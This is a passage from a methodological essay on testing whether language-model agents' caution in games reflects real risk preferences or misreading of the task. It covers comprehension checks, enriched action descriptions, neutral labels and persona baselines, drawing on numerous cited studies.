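Neither of these audits included questions about the next state, which the small Qwen model answered badly. Huynh and colleagues also chose models of the kind a company might use to run many agents at once, and the strongest current models may well do better.

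### Legal moves and good moves

An agent can also follow the rules without knowing which moves are good. Ludo is a board game in which players roll a die to race four pieces each around a track, and can send an opponent's piece back to the start by landing on it. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models the rules and 480 board positions, but no list of legal moves. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves less than 1% of the time.

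When the models could either bring a piece home or capture an opponent's piece, DeepSeek-Chat always captured, while Haiku brought its piece home 88% of the time. A model can know which moves are legal without knowing how much a capture improves its chance of winning. Either model could have been wrong about that, so these choices alone don't show that DeepSeek-Chat is bold or Haiku cautious.

Jain and Kumar also compared the models' choices with those of a search program that looks two moves ahead. All six models agreed with it only 40% to 46% of the time, from which the researchers conclude that more than half of the models' moves were suboptimal. That conclusion seems too strong, because the program won only 59% of its games against a simple rule that looks one move ahead, so its choices are a rough guide to good play. A player moving at random would also often agree with the program,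 since there are at most four pieces to choose from.

In this benchmark, at least, how often a model followed the rules was a poor guide to how well it chose. Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the race audit, made illegal moves in about 39% of positions, yet it agreed with the program 46% of the time, as often as any other model.

### Setting the pass mark

A suitable pass mark depends partly on the score expected from guessing and the number of rounds in the task. Huynh and colleagues' comparison of two plans had three possible answers, so blind guessing would score 33%, the same as Qwen3-235B's score. If errors are independent, an agent that updates the state correctly 95% of the time has only a 63% chance of completing nine rounds without an error (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

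The pass mark should be strictest for facts that could change the choice. In the race example, an error of half a step was enough to change the choice from Unsafe to Safe, but forgetting that the race lasts at least five rounds would have made no difference in that position. A wrong answer is also better evidence of confusion if it predicts what the agent then does, as the miscounted lead does.

Retries make a test easier to pass, and more so for a model than for a person. Fernández Domingos and Han excluded participants who failed the comprehension test five times. People can learn between attempts, while a model that starts afresh each time cannot but may still pass by chance. If it answers a question correctly 37% of the time, it has a 90% chance of being right at least once in five independent attempts.

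Evaluators should fix the pass mark and exclusion rules before they see the results, as Pham and colleagues require for their strongest category of evidence. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose the mark that leaves the most interesting findings. Pham and colleagues also show that evaluators need not discard the data when a model fails a test. In a version of the race that replaced the action names with arbitrary letters, the model got only 12.5% of state updates and 17.2% of final scores right. The researchers still reported its choices, but as responses to the prompt rather than as evidence of informed play.

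### Asking before or during play

Testing before the game is simpler and lets the evaluator choose positions that cover every rule. But an agent that passes at the start may lose track by the seventh round, and its answers may change as the game goes on. When asked to compare two plans, Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 24 of 30 games. In the first round it always answered that contributing nothing was better. By the last round it had become more accurate at a 90% risk and less accurate at a 10% risk.

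Asking an agent questions during play can change how it plays. Pham and colleagues cite an experiment in which models coordinated better and scored higher when they had to predict the other player's move before acting. A question about expected payoffs could similarly lead an agent to do a calculation it would otherwise have skipped.

Huynh and colleagues avoided this by asking each question in a separate call. The model saw the same rules and history as when it chose its move, but with a question in place of the request to contribute. Its answer never entered the game. Average contributions in these games differed from those in the original games by at most 0.6 units out of 40. This was easy because their models had no memory between calls. If an agent keeps a running conversation, the evaluator can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

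Evaluators can also use the answers to improve the prompt. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, questioned models in every round of 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. They revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered well. Stating each player's total points helped, because the model no longer had to add them up. The revised prompt is a fair test if the agent will also see such totals in deployment. Otherwise, the test leaves out a source of error that the agent will face there.

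### Failed runs and unreadable replies

Dropping every run in which the agent fails the test leaves a selected sample. In the race, an agent that always plays Safe against a Safe rival only has to count whole steps, while mixed play involves half-steps. If agents lose track more often in mixed games, dropping failed runs will leave too large a share of games with only Safe choices, and the model will look more cautious than it is.

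Jain and Kumar calculated each model's preferences from its legal moves only, which can leave a small sample. In 40 positions, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between capturing a piece and moving one along the final stretch towards home, and 68% of its answers were illegal. Its 15% capture rate is therefore based on about 13 positions, presumably the easier ones.

Human samples have the same problem. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Some of the others failed the comprehension test, while others waited too long for a partner, ran out of time or had a partner who dropped out.

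It is reasonable to report the choices twice, once for all runs and once for those that passed the comprehension test, with the number of failures in each condition. If both sets of results support the same conclusion, the exclusions matter little. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) reports a similar check for failed replies. Restoring the affected data left its main classifications unchanged in one task, though the paper cautions that such a check cannot show what the missing replies would have been.

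Unreadable replies need a separate rule because the game can't continue without an action. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program records an error and plays action B. Suppose a program for the race plays Safe by default, and in the fifth round of the example the agent decides on Unsafe but writes its answer in the wrong format. If the race goes on, the agent is level with its rival instead of half a step ahead, and a rival that copies the last move will play Safe next. Both changes affect the agent's later choices.

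*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The program prompts the agent once more, and if that fails, the researchers leave the round out of their statistics. The program never infers an action from words in the reply. This keeps invented choices out of the totals, but the failure can still affect later rounds if the game continues.

Retries can make malformed replies very rare. Huynh and colleagues retried up to three times, with a higher length limit if the first reply had been cut off. In 187,000 decisions, no reply was unreadable, and only two lacked the required final line.

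### Answering and acting

An agent that passes a thorough test may still not use what it knows when it acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a simple grid world in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), 89% of a model's written rationales were correct, but it did not always act on them. Several of the models that answered Huynh and colleagues' comparison question correctly still contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. For that question, the models were shown two plans and had to pick the one worth more. To make a move, they only had to give a number, which they could do without comparing the plans.

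## Describing actions by their consequences

An agent that knows an action only by its name has to guess what the action does. In the invented Diplomacy game, the agent guessed that holding would fortify its cities. An enriched description states the action's consequences. For "hold", it could read: "The army stays where it is. It defends with a strength of one, plus one for each army that supports it." If the agent then orders one army to support the other, its earlier hold orders probably came from misunderstanding the action.

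Agents outside games often have to rely on poor descriptions too. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 software tools that agents can use through a common connection standard. A language model graded the descriptions and found at least one defect in 97.1% of them and an unclear statement of the tool's purpose in 56%. In one example, a finance tool's description mentions a start and an end but doesn't explain how to enter the dates. When a user asks about last March, the agent requests several years of share prices. Someone who saw only the requests might mistake this for thoroughness.

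Researchers can have the same trouble with their own experiments. According to *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), most behavioural studies of language-model agents do not separate what the agent must decide from the wording of the task.

### Writing the description

The evaluator should state what each action changes, when, with what probability, for whom, and whether the agent can undo it. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) gives a similar list for software tools: what the tool does, when to use it, its inputs, its side effects and how to handle errors. In a test of preferences, the evaluator must leave out "when to use it", because advice on when to gamble would tell the agent which choice to make, and that choice is what the test measures.

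Each field gives the agent information that it might otherwise guess. For instance, Masumori and Ikegami's warning that an agent entering the poison "will die soon" left out the number of steps. Words like "may" and "likely" similarly leave the probability unspecified. Reversibility matters because a risk-neutral agent can also have good reason to prefer a step it can take back, since it may learn something in the meantime.

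Every action's description needs the same fields, in the same order and at about the same length. If only the risky action has a line about what can go wrong, the agent may avoid that action just because of the extra line. If an action has no effect of some kind, its description should give a zero rather than skip the field. Descriptions should also leave out praise and warnings ("prudent", "reckless", "beware").

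Suppose that a bare menu for the AI development race reads "Choose Safe or Unsafe." This is an enriched version for the condition with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Field | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Your company moves forward 1 step. It earns 1.0 points if the rival plays Safe and 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. | Your company moves forward 1.5 steps. It earns 2.4 points if the rival plays Safe and 2.0 if the rival plays Unsafe. |
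| When | The steps and points count as soon as both companies have chosen. The risk counts when the race ends. | The steps and points count as soon as both companies have chosen. The risk counts when the race ends. |
| With what probability | This adds 0 to your Unsafe rounds. If your company wins or ties, its final score becomes 0 with probability 60% × (your Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds). | This adds 1 to your Unsafe rounds. If your company wins or ties, its final score becomes 0 with probability 60% × (your Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds). |
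| For whom | The rival earns 1.0 points if it plays Safe and 2.4 if it plays Unsafe. | The rival earns 0.6 points if it plays Safe and 2.0 if it plays Unsafe. |
| Can you undo it | No. Later choices can change your share of Unsafe rounds, but not this choice. | No. Later choices can change your share of Unsafe rounds, but not this choice. |

The two columns differ only in their numbers. "Its final score becomes 0" means the same as "it suffers a setback and loses everything" but is less alarming. The prize of 100 points and the rule for ending the race can stay in the general instructions because they don't depend on which action the agent picks.

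Unlike the bare menu, the row about the rival shows that playing Unsafe reduces the rival's payoff by 0.4 points whatever the rival does. An agent might therefore play Safe out of consideration for the other company rather than risk aversion. The labels Safe and Unsafe remain and may still influence the choice. Changing them while adding the descriptions would mix two effects, so an evaluator should vary the labels separately and then in combination with the descriptions.

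### The decision card in the race

Pham and colleagues tested a related change, apparently on the small Qwen model from their audit. Agents played the race with either the ordinary prompt alone or the same prompt plus a decision card. The card had four rows, one for each combination of the agent's choice and the rival's, and each row gave the agent's resulting points, progress and setback risk. The card did not show what the rival would do or when the race would end.

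Each condition had 30 races and 558 decisions, and matched races lasted equally long. The agents played Unsafe 52.0% of the time without the card (95% interval 48.0% to 55.9%) and 60.8% of the time with it (51.2% to 67.9%).

The overlap between the intervals does not show that the card had no effect, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. It is better to look at the difference itself, which is 8.8 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of races as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.4 to 18 points. The data suggest an increase in Unsafe play but are compatible with no change. A comparison within matched pairs of races might be more precise, but the paper gives only the separate intervals. With this much variation, an unpaired experiment would need about 70 races per condition for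 an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.8 points.

The interval is also about twice as wide with the card, although the number of decisions is the same. Pham and colleagues grouped decisions by race where they could, so the extra width suggests that races differed more from one another when the agents had the card. Perhaps the agents stuck to one action for longer, or responded more strongly to the risk level.

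Only two of the 60 first-round choices (3.3%) changed. The card added little in that round because the audited model could already look up one-round payoffs perfectly. In later rounds, the card also gave the agents' progress and risk, which depend on the history that the model had trouble tracking. The later differences may have come from this help, or from a few early changes that altered the rest of the race. An evaluator could separate these explanations by saving positions from finished races and asking the model to choose in each, once with the card and once without. Pham and colleagues used this method in another experiment, on the game's wording.

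The card showing the consequences did not raise the model's payoffs, which averaged 42.77 points without it and 42.21 with it. Two companies that both played Safe throughout would have averaged about 59 points, so the payoffs do not suggest that the model was too cautious without the card.

The card may also have favoured Unsafe by its choice of facts, even if every fact on it was true. Unsafe gives more points and more progress in every row, and only the risk figure counts against it. The agent had to remember from the rules that a setback would also wipe out its share of the 100-point prize.

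### Gambles stated and gambles shown

An evaluator can state a gamble's probabilities or show the agent the gamble's past payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the two formats in 20 models and 360 people. Six of the models were intermediate training stages of others in the study. All participants chose one option from each of the same three pairs, in versions with gains and with losses. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 against 3,500 for certain. In the history format, participants saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

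The researchers found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, chose much like a risk-neutral agent, which maximises expected value. Across both formats, the choices of the three leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's choices. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people.

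The paper shows the change between formats only as a plot, but the decision models that Ge and colleagues fitted to the choices indicate its rough size. One fitted number, which they call decisiveness, measures how consistently an agent picks the option it values more. An agent with decisiveness near zero chooses almost at random. The fitting procedure allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000.

| Participant | Gains, stated | Gains, history | Losses, stated | Losses, history |
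|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 460 | 802 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 1,000 | 711 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 147 | 857 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 221 | 4.8 | 244 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 181 | 11 | 149 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 27 | 2.6 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
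| People | 96 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in decisiveness from 815 to 147 has little effect on its choices. Suppose one option is worth 0.1 more than the other, on a scale where the largest payoff counts as 1. An agent with a decisiveness of 100 or more practically always takes the better option. At 4.8, Claude Haiku's value for gains in the history format, an agent takes it only 62% of the time.

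The contrast is less clear in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ge and colleagues report large gaps between the formats for most of these models, including reasoning models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains. All the models in the study are now at least a generation old.

I would not put much weight on the change in risk attitude that the same fits appear to show. GPT-4.1's risk parameter, where 1 means risk-neutral, rose from 0.79 with stated gambles to 1.53 with histories. For gains, that would be a switch from mild risk aversion to risk seeking.

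The fitted model matched GPT-4.1's choices poorly in both formats, and the stated format had only six distinct questions. With stated gambles, GPT-5.1's fitted value for this parameter, 0.87, falls outside its 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

A history also carries less information than a stated probability. If an option pays out 10% of the time, about 12% of histories with 20 outcomes will contain no win (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An agent that avoids the option after seeing such a history has read it correctly. Evaluators who use histories should compare each choice with the outcomes the agent saw. Asking for a one-sentence reason also changed many models' choices, so evaluators should request the same form of answer in both formats.

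### What a change in caution can mean

Suppose an agent values the even chance of $100 from the $40 example, first with a bare menu that leaves the odds unclear and then with an enriched one that states them. Its caution may disappear, persist, grow or reverse. The table gives one agent for each case, using the formula for constant absolute risk aversion from the first section:

| Caution after enrichment | Certainty equivalent, bare menu | Certainty equivalent, enriched menu | An agent that would do this |
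|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | $30 | $50 | Risk-neutral, had believed the chance was 30% |
| Persists | $38 | $38 | Risk-averse (a = 0.01), had the odds right |
| Grows | $48 | $38 | Risk-averse (a = 0.01), had believed the chance was 60% |
| Reverses | $42 | $62 | Risk-seeking (a = −0.01), had believed the chance was 30% |

An agent's loss of caution once actions are described by their consequences is the clearest sign that it had misread the task. But if the bare menu gave no odds, the agent had nothing to misread, and its caution may have been a sensible response to missing information. Asking the agent to estimate the odds before the change helps to distinguish the two cases.

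Caution that persists under the new description can be called a preference only if the description covered whatever the agent had got wrong and the agent used it. An agent that averages the numbers incorrectly, or always picks the first option, may appear just as cautious as before.

If the agent becomes more cautious, a mistake may have been hiding its risk aversion, as in the third row, or the new text may have drawn its attention to losses. A reversal deserves the most suspicion, because explaining it by misunderstanding requires both a misreading and a preference in the opposite direction. Often a simpler explanation is that the new description pushes the agent towards the gamble.

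Real results can fall between these cases. In the race, the share of Safe choices fell from 48.0% to 39.2% with the decision card, so caution may have decreased, but it did not disappear.

### When the text does the work

The main objection to enrichment is that the richer text may influence the agent's choice or do its calculation for it. There is good evidence that better descriptions change more than an agent's understanding. When Hasan and colleagues completed the defective tool descriptions, agents succeeded more often, by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also took about 67% more steps, and performance fell in 16.67% of cases. In a test of risk attitudes, the extra steps could easily make an agent look more careful.

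More detail does not always help, either. Müller's *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash learn which tools worked best, with the tools identified by numbers, names, names with descriptions, or numbers with descriptions. The model usually did well with names and descriptions. But when both the tasks and the tools kept changing, it earned more with names alone, perhaps because there was less text to misinterpret. Each setting had only five or seven trials.

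The worry about calculation is harder to answer, because understanding an action partly overlaps with working out its value. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines games in which models favoured the letter A over B. When the prompt stated the model's belief about its opponent, this bias was smaller and the model was more likely to choose B when B was the best reply. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares agents that see their past rewards with agents that see how much better they could have done. The second group has less to work out but must interpret a new kind of number.

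An evaluator can use two enriched versions of the task. The first gives the payoffs and probabilities and leaves the agent to calculate the expected values. The second also gives the expected value of each option. If the agent is cautious in the first version but not the second, it probably understood the options and miscalculated. But the second version is a poor test of how the agent plays unaided, because an agent could look risk-neutral just by picking the larger number.

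An evaluator can check whether extra text alone changes the model's choice by adding irrelevant text of the same length and layout. For the decision card, this could be a four-row table of the companies' founding years and office sizes. Pham and colleagues used a neutral sentence of matching length when they studied personas, but they compared the card only with the ordinary prompt. If the irrelevant table raised Unsafe play as much as the card did, better understanding would not explain the increase.

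Adding facts one at a time shows which ones matter. Testing every combination of five fields would take 32 versions, but twelve are enough to compare the bare menu, the full description, each field alone, and the full description with each field missing. The versions with a field missing are usually easier to interpret, because a single fact can mislead. If the race menu gave only points and progress, Unsafe would look better in every respect. Hasan and colleagues removed parts of their tool descriptions in a similar way and found no combination that worked best for every model and task. Dropping the examples caused no statistically significant loss in performance, which suggests that an evaluator can often keep the text shorter.

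The evaluator should also repeat the comprehension test after the change, including some questions that the agent cannot answer by copying from the new text. The small Qwen model still made mistakes when given a verified calculator result. If an agent's answers improve and its caution disappears in the same situations, a misreading probably caused the caution. If the choices change but the answers do not, the new wording may have influenced the choices. If the answers improve but the choices stay the same, the agent had misunderstood something, but that did not cause its caution.

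## Neutral wording, labels and personas as baselines

The names Safe and Unsafe, which the enriched menu for the AI development race kept, can sway an agent. So can the story around the game, or a persona, which is a sentence in the prompt telling the model what kind of decision-maker to be. To measure these influences, an evaluator needs a neutral baseline with the same rules and payoffs but no wording, label or persona that suggests caution or boldness.

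Researchers use four such baselines, often in combination:

| Baseline | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Any instruction about character | The model's trained default manner, such as that of a helpful assistant |
| Neutral persona of equal length | The advantage that other personas have just by being there and adding text | Traits that the sentence suggests by accident |
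| Plain wording of the story | Drama, moral overtones and familiar settings | The look of a textbook exercise |
| Opaque action codes | The everyday meaning of the action names | A bias towards certain letters, and more to remember |

### An empty persona and a neutral one

The simplest baseline is to leave out the persona, but the model still has default tendencies. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. In one condition, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with a one-sentence description of an agreeable character, and 1.9% with a one-sentence description of a disagreeable one. Since opposite characters had almost the same effect, having any persona at all may reduce refusals. Bose suggests testing this with a persona that has no traits, such as a bare name.

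Writing a persona that is neutral about risk is hard. One model almost always chose a sure outcome over a gamble when it had no persona, but did so only about half the time when the prompt called it "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others", a description with no obvious connection to risk. In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking* (DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt, 2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the risky action in Stag Hunt 12.91% of the time as "an introverted person" and 100% of the time as "an extroverted person".

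A neutral baseline needs to match the persona prompt in layout as well as length. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, writing this persona as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's by only 1 point.

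### Stories and codes in the AI race

Pham and colleagues presented the AI development race to the small Qwen model through eight stories, with the rules unchanged. In a story about technology, the model never played Unsafe at any of the three risk levels. In the other stories, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. An evaluator who had used only the technology story could have reported that the model was extremely cautious.

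The prompts also replaced the names Safe and Unsafe with the codes P and Q, with P standing for Safe in some repetitions and Q in the others. Play in six stories differed from play in an abstract control version when P stood for Safe, but all these differences vanished when Q did. The largest difference was 34.0 percentage points across whole races, and 16.7 points when the researchers asked the model for a single choice in each of a set of saved positions.

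Attitudes to risk cannot explain why a story's effect would depend on which letter means Safe, but a letter bias might. If the model favoured Q, that bias would add to any preference for Safe when Q stood for Safe, leaving the story little room to change the choice. When P stood for Safe, the bias would work against that preference, and the story could be enough to change the choice. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

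The result is limited because the researchers assigned the codes by whether a repetition's number was odd or even, so any other difference between odd and even repetitions could have contributed to the effect. They could have avoided this by running every repetition twice with the same random seed, once with each assignment.

The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, getting most state updates and final scores wrong. Its first-round choices were the same in all the stories and differed only once it had a history to follow. The stories may therefore have affected how the model handled a history it could not track, so the result is poor evidence that the stories changed an informed preference.

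Codes are still useful if the evaluator assigns them at random. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes games in which 25 models chose between options with randomised labels such as J and F. Randomising matters because models do not treat letters as interchangeable. The models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* favoured A even when the researchers switched the order of the actions.

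Randomly assigning letters to actions stops a letter bias from consistently favouring one action, but it also makes preferences look weaker. Suppose an agent ignores the payoffs and picks its favourite letter in 20% of rounds, but considers the payoffs and chooses Safe in the other 80%. Its favourite letter stands for Safe half the time, so it plays Safe in only 80% + 10% = 90% of rounds.

### Familiar words and flipped payoffs

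Action names can be so familiar that a model ignores the consequences the prompt assigns to them. Ong (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*. In the standard version, prisoners who both cooperate serve one year each, and prisoners who both defect serve three. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The flipped version swapped the two words, so that "defect" had the consequences of cooperating and vice versa. An agent that chooses by consequences should swap its choices too.

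Ong used three wordings. One named the game as an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Another dropped the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The neutral wording described a competition in which players lose dollars and choose X or Y. This table shows how often GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo chose "defect", or Y in the neutral wording, in the first round. The arrows run from the standard to the flipped payoffs:

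| Wording | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | GPT-4o | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Game named | Mistral-Nemo | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Game not named | GPT-4o | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% |
| Game not named | Mistral-Nemo | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Neutral, X and Y | GPT-4o | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% |
| Neutral, X and Y | Mistral-Nemo | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, flipping the payoffs did not change the models' behaviour. GPT-4o adapted partly when the name was removed, but both models adapted clearly only with the neutral wording. In one explanation, GPT-4o plainly misread the payoffs. It gave the right prison sentences for two players who make the same choice, but assumed that a lone defector still went free, as in the standard game.

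With the name removed, GPT-4o adapted less when it reasoned first. Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's presumptions, but the evidence is weak because each rate comes from only 20 runs. A gap as large as the one between 35% and 70% would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

Ong's neutral wording changed the story and the currency as well as the action names, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt step by step. Three larger open models always cooperated when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma. They still cooperated at least 89% of the time after the researchers removed the name and rescaled the payoffs. Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" then cut cooperation to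 between 36% and 52%.

Neutral names did not make the models play well. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random games with the Circle and Square labels and compared the models' play with the games' equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The best of four models came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, and the worst did so in none. Cooperation rates near 50% may therefore be due as much to confusion about the game as to strategic reasoning.

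Naming a well-known experiment in the prompt can also produce its textbook result. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B took the sure option almost every time in Bose's test, whether the prompt described the outcomes as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains but only 37.5% for losses, roughly as people do. A neutral baseline should therefore leave out the name of the game or experiment.

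The two models Ong tested date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. Newer models are still sensitive to wording in a different kind of test. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares models' advice when a prompt describes the same probabilities as gains or as losses. GPT-5's advice changed category in 33.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 22.8%. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, which an evaluator can measure by repeating the same wording. The results also don't show whether current models would ignore flipped payoffs as GPT-4o did.

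Neutral labels can make a model appear more cautious as well as less. In the Stag Hunt that DeAngelo and colleagues used, hunting the stag earns 9 points if both players do it and 1 point otherwise, while hunting the hare always earns 8. GPT-4o-mini chose the stag 61.13% of the time with these labels, but 1.07% of the time when the researchers renamed the actions Option A and Option B.

Neither figure is obviously the model's real attitude to risk. If p is the chance that the other player hunts the stag, a risk-neutral player should do so only if:

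9p + 1 × (1 − p) > 8, which means p > 7/8

We would therefore expect a risk-neutral player who is less than 87.5% sure that its partner will hunt the stag to almost never hunt it either. The animal names may have reminded the model of the textbook game and made coordination on the stag seem more likely. The hare was also always Option B, and the paper does not report a version with the letters swapped. A bias towards the second option, which Herr and colleagues found in the related model GPT-4o, could have contributed to the apparent caution.

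### What obeying a persona shows

Pham and colleagues also gave models personas at six levels of risk tolerance, adapted from the Eckel–Grossman task, in which people choose one of six gambles. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The increases for three other models fell within this range.

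These large effects show only that a model follows the persona, not that it has a risk preference. A risk-averse model and a risk-seeking model that are both good at following instructions will both play Unsafe if the prompt tells them to act as a bold executive. The evaluator therefore learns almost nothing about either model's own preference from that choice. A weak response is also hard to interpret, since the model may be bad at following personas, understand the sentence differently or have a preference that counteracts the persona.

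The human data in the same paper show how much a persona differs from a measured preference. The 341 participants completed the gamble task before the race, and their choices in it were almost uncorrelated with how often they played Unsafe (r = −0.015). The average rate of Unsafe play was between 49% and 62% at every level of risk tolerance.

An agent with a cautious persona can choose an action called Safe by matching the two words, without looking at the payoffs or understanding the game. If the actions are labelled with opaque codes instead, a persona could serve as a comprehension test, since an agent told to be as cautious as possible should be able to identify the cautious action from its consequences. If it fails, its choices without a persona are hard to interpret as well.

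A persona from the middle of the scale is not a neutral baseline. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in about 25% of decisions without a persona and 38% with the two middle personas. GPT-5.4-nano's rate rose from about 84% to 95%. Pham and colleagues don't report separate results for their neutral sentence of matching length, so we don't know how much of these increases came from simply having a persona.

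The name that researchers give a persona may not fit its text. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had copies of Llama-3.3-70B forage at nine locations, first alone and then in pairs. Location 1 paid 1 point, location 2 paid 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. The higher locations were closer to a predator whose attack cost 10 points, and the agents had to learn the chance of an attack from experience. This table shows how they played in the second half of the rounds they played alone:

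| Persona | Average location | Average points per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.26 | 11.62 | 23.8% |
| "Risk-averse" | 3.11 | 7.70 | 14.5% |
| "Neutral" | 4.45 | 12.09 | 26.6% |
| "Risky" | 7.18 | 14.68 | 58.1% |

Without a persona, the model was somewhat more cautious than people, who chose location 4.94 on average. The fitted risk parameter, where 1 means risk-neutral and lower values mean risk-averse, was 0.65 for the model and 0.74 for people. With the "neutral" persona, an instruction to weigh risk and safety about equally, the agent played almost the same way as with no persona, so these two baselines support each other.

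The "risk-averse" persona actually described a risk-neutral agent. Its instructions were that the best choice has "the highest average payoff" and that the agent should "weigh the gain and the loss evenly". Yet agents with this persona played the most cautiously of all and earned the fewest points. Their fitted risk parameter was 0.33, which would count as strong risk aversion.

These agents did badly at the goal in their own prompt, so a mistake explains their caution better than a preference does. They may have stayed near the start and rarely seen the average reward at the higher locations. Okada and colleagues had also tried two personas that did include advice to avoid risk, but every agent with them stayed at location 1 in every round. They dropped those personas and chose three others for the differences in behaviour they produced. This suited their purpose of pairing cautious agents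 with bold ones, but a reader who saw only the personas' names would think the model had obeyed an instruction to avoid risk.

### Crossing descriptions with labels

Enriched descriptions and neutral labels both remove possible causes of misreading, and an evaluator can test them together in a two-by-two design. Suppose an agent makes 200 independent first-round choices in each of four versions of the AI race. The descriptions are either bare or enriched, and the labels are either Safe and Unsafe or the codes X and Y, assigned at random. These invented numbers show how often the agent chooses the cautious action:

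| | Safe and Unsafe | X and Y | Effect of the loaded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare description | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Enriched description | 45% | 40% | +5 points |
| Effect of enrichment | −35 points | −10 points | |

The average effect of each change is the mean of its two differences, and the interaction is the difference between them:

Loaded labels: (30 + 5) / 2 = +17.5 points

Enrichment: (−35 − 10) / 2 = −22.5 points

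Interaction: 5 − 30 = −25 points

The interaction is the most informative of the three effects. The word "Safe" adds 30 points when the agent has little other information but only 5 when it is given the consequences, so the average label effect of 17.5 points describes neither row well. The 95% interval for those 5 points runs from about −5 to 15, so the remaining effect could be zero. Most of the caution in the original version therefore came from the agent inferring what "Safe" meant.

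An agent that doesn't know what X and Y do will choose the cautious action half the time, whatever its attitude to risk, so the 50% in the bare version with codes doesn't measure moderate caution. The drop from 50% to 40% is thus a change from guessing to an informed choice. The 40% is the best starting point for measuring a preference, but the evaluator must still work out what a risk-neutral agent would choose.

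If the enriched version with loaded labels had come to 70%, the labels would add 30 points in both rows and the interaction would be zero. The agent would be following the word "Safe" even after reading the consequences, perhaps because it took the name as a recommendation. If both enriched versions had come to 80%, neither the labels nor missing information would explain the caution, and a preference would be a more plausible explanation, provided the agent also passed a comprehension test.

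Estimating interactions takes a lot of data. The interval for this interaction extends about 13 points either side of the estimate, making it twice as wide as the intervals for the average effects. The evaluator would need four times as many choices to estimate the interaction as precisely as those effects.

### Reporting several baselines

Ong recommends symbolic, neutral task descriptions wherever possible. This is reasonable advice for finding presumptions, but bare numbers can also influence a model. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios shifted 14 models towards self-interested play. Their choices matched the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. A prompt can also reveal too much about the kind of task. In the Sugarscape study, a single sentence about a simulation game made GPT-4o's attacks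 rare.

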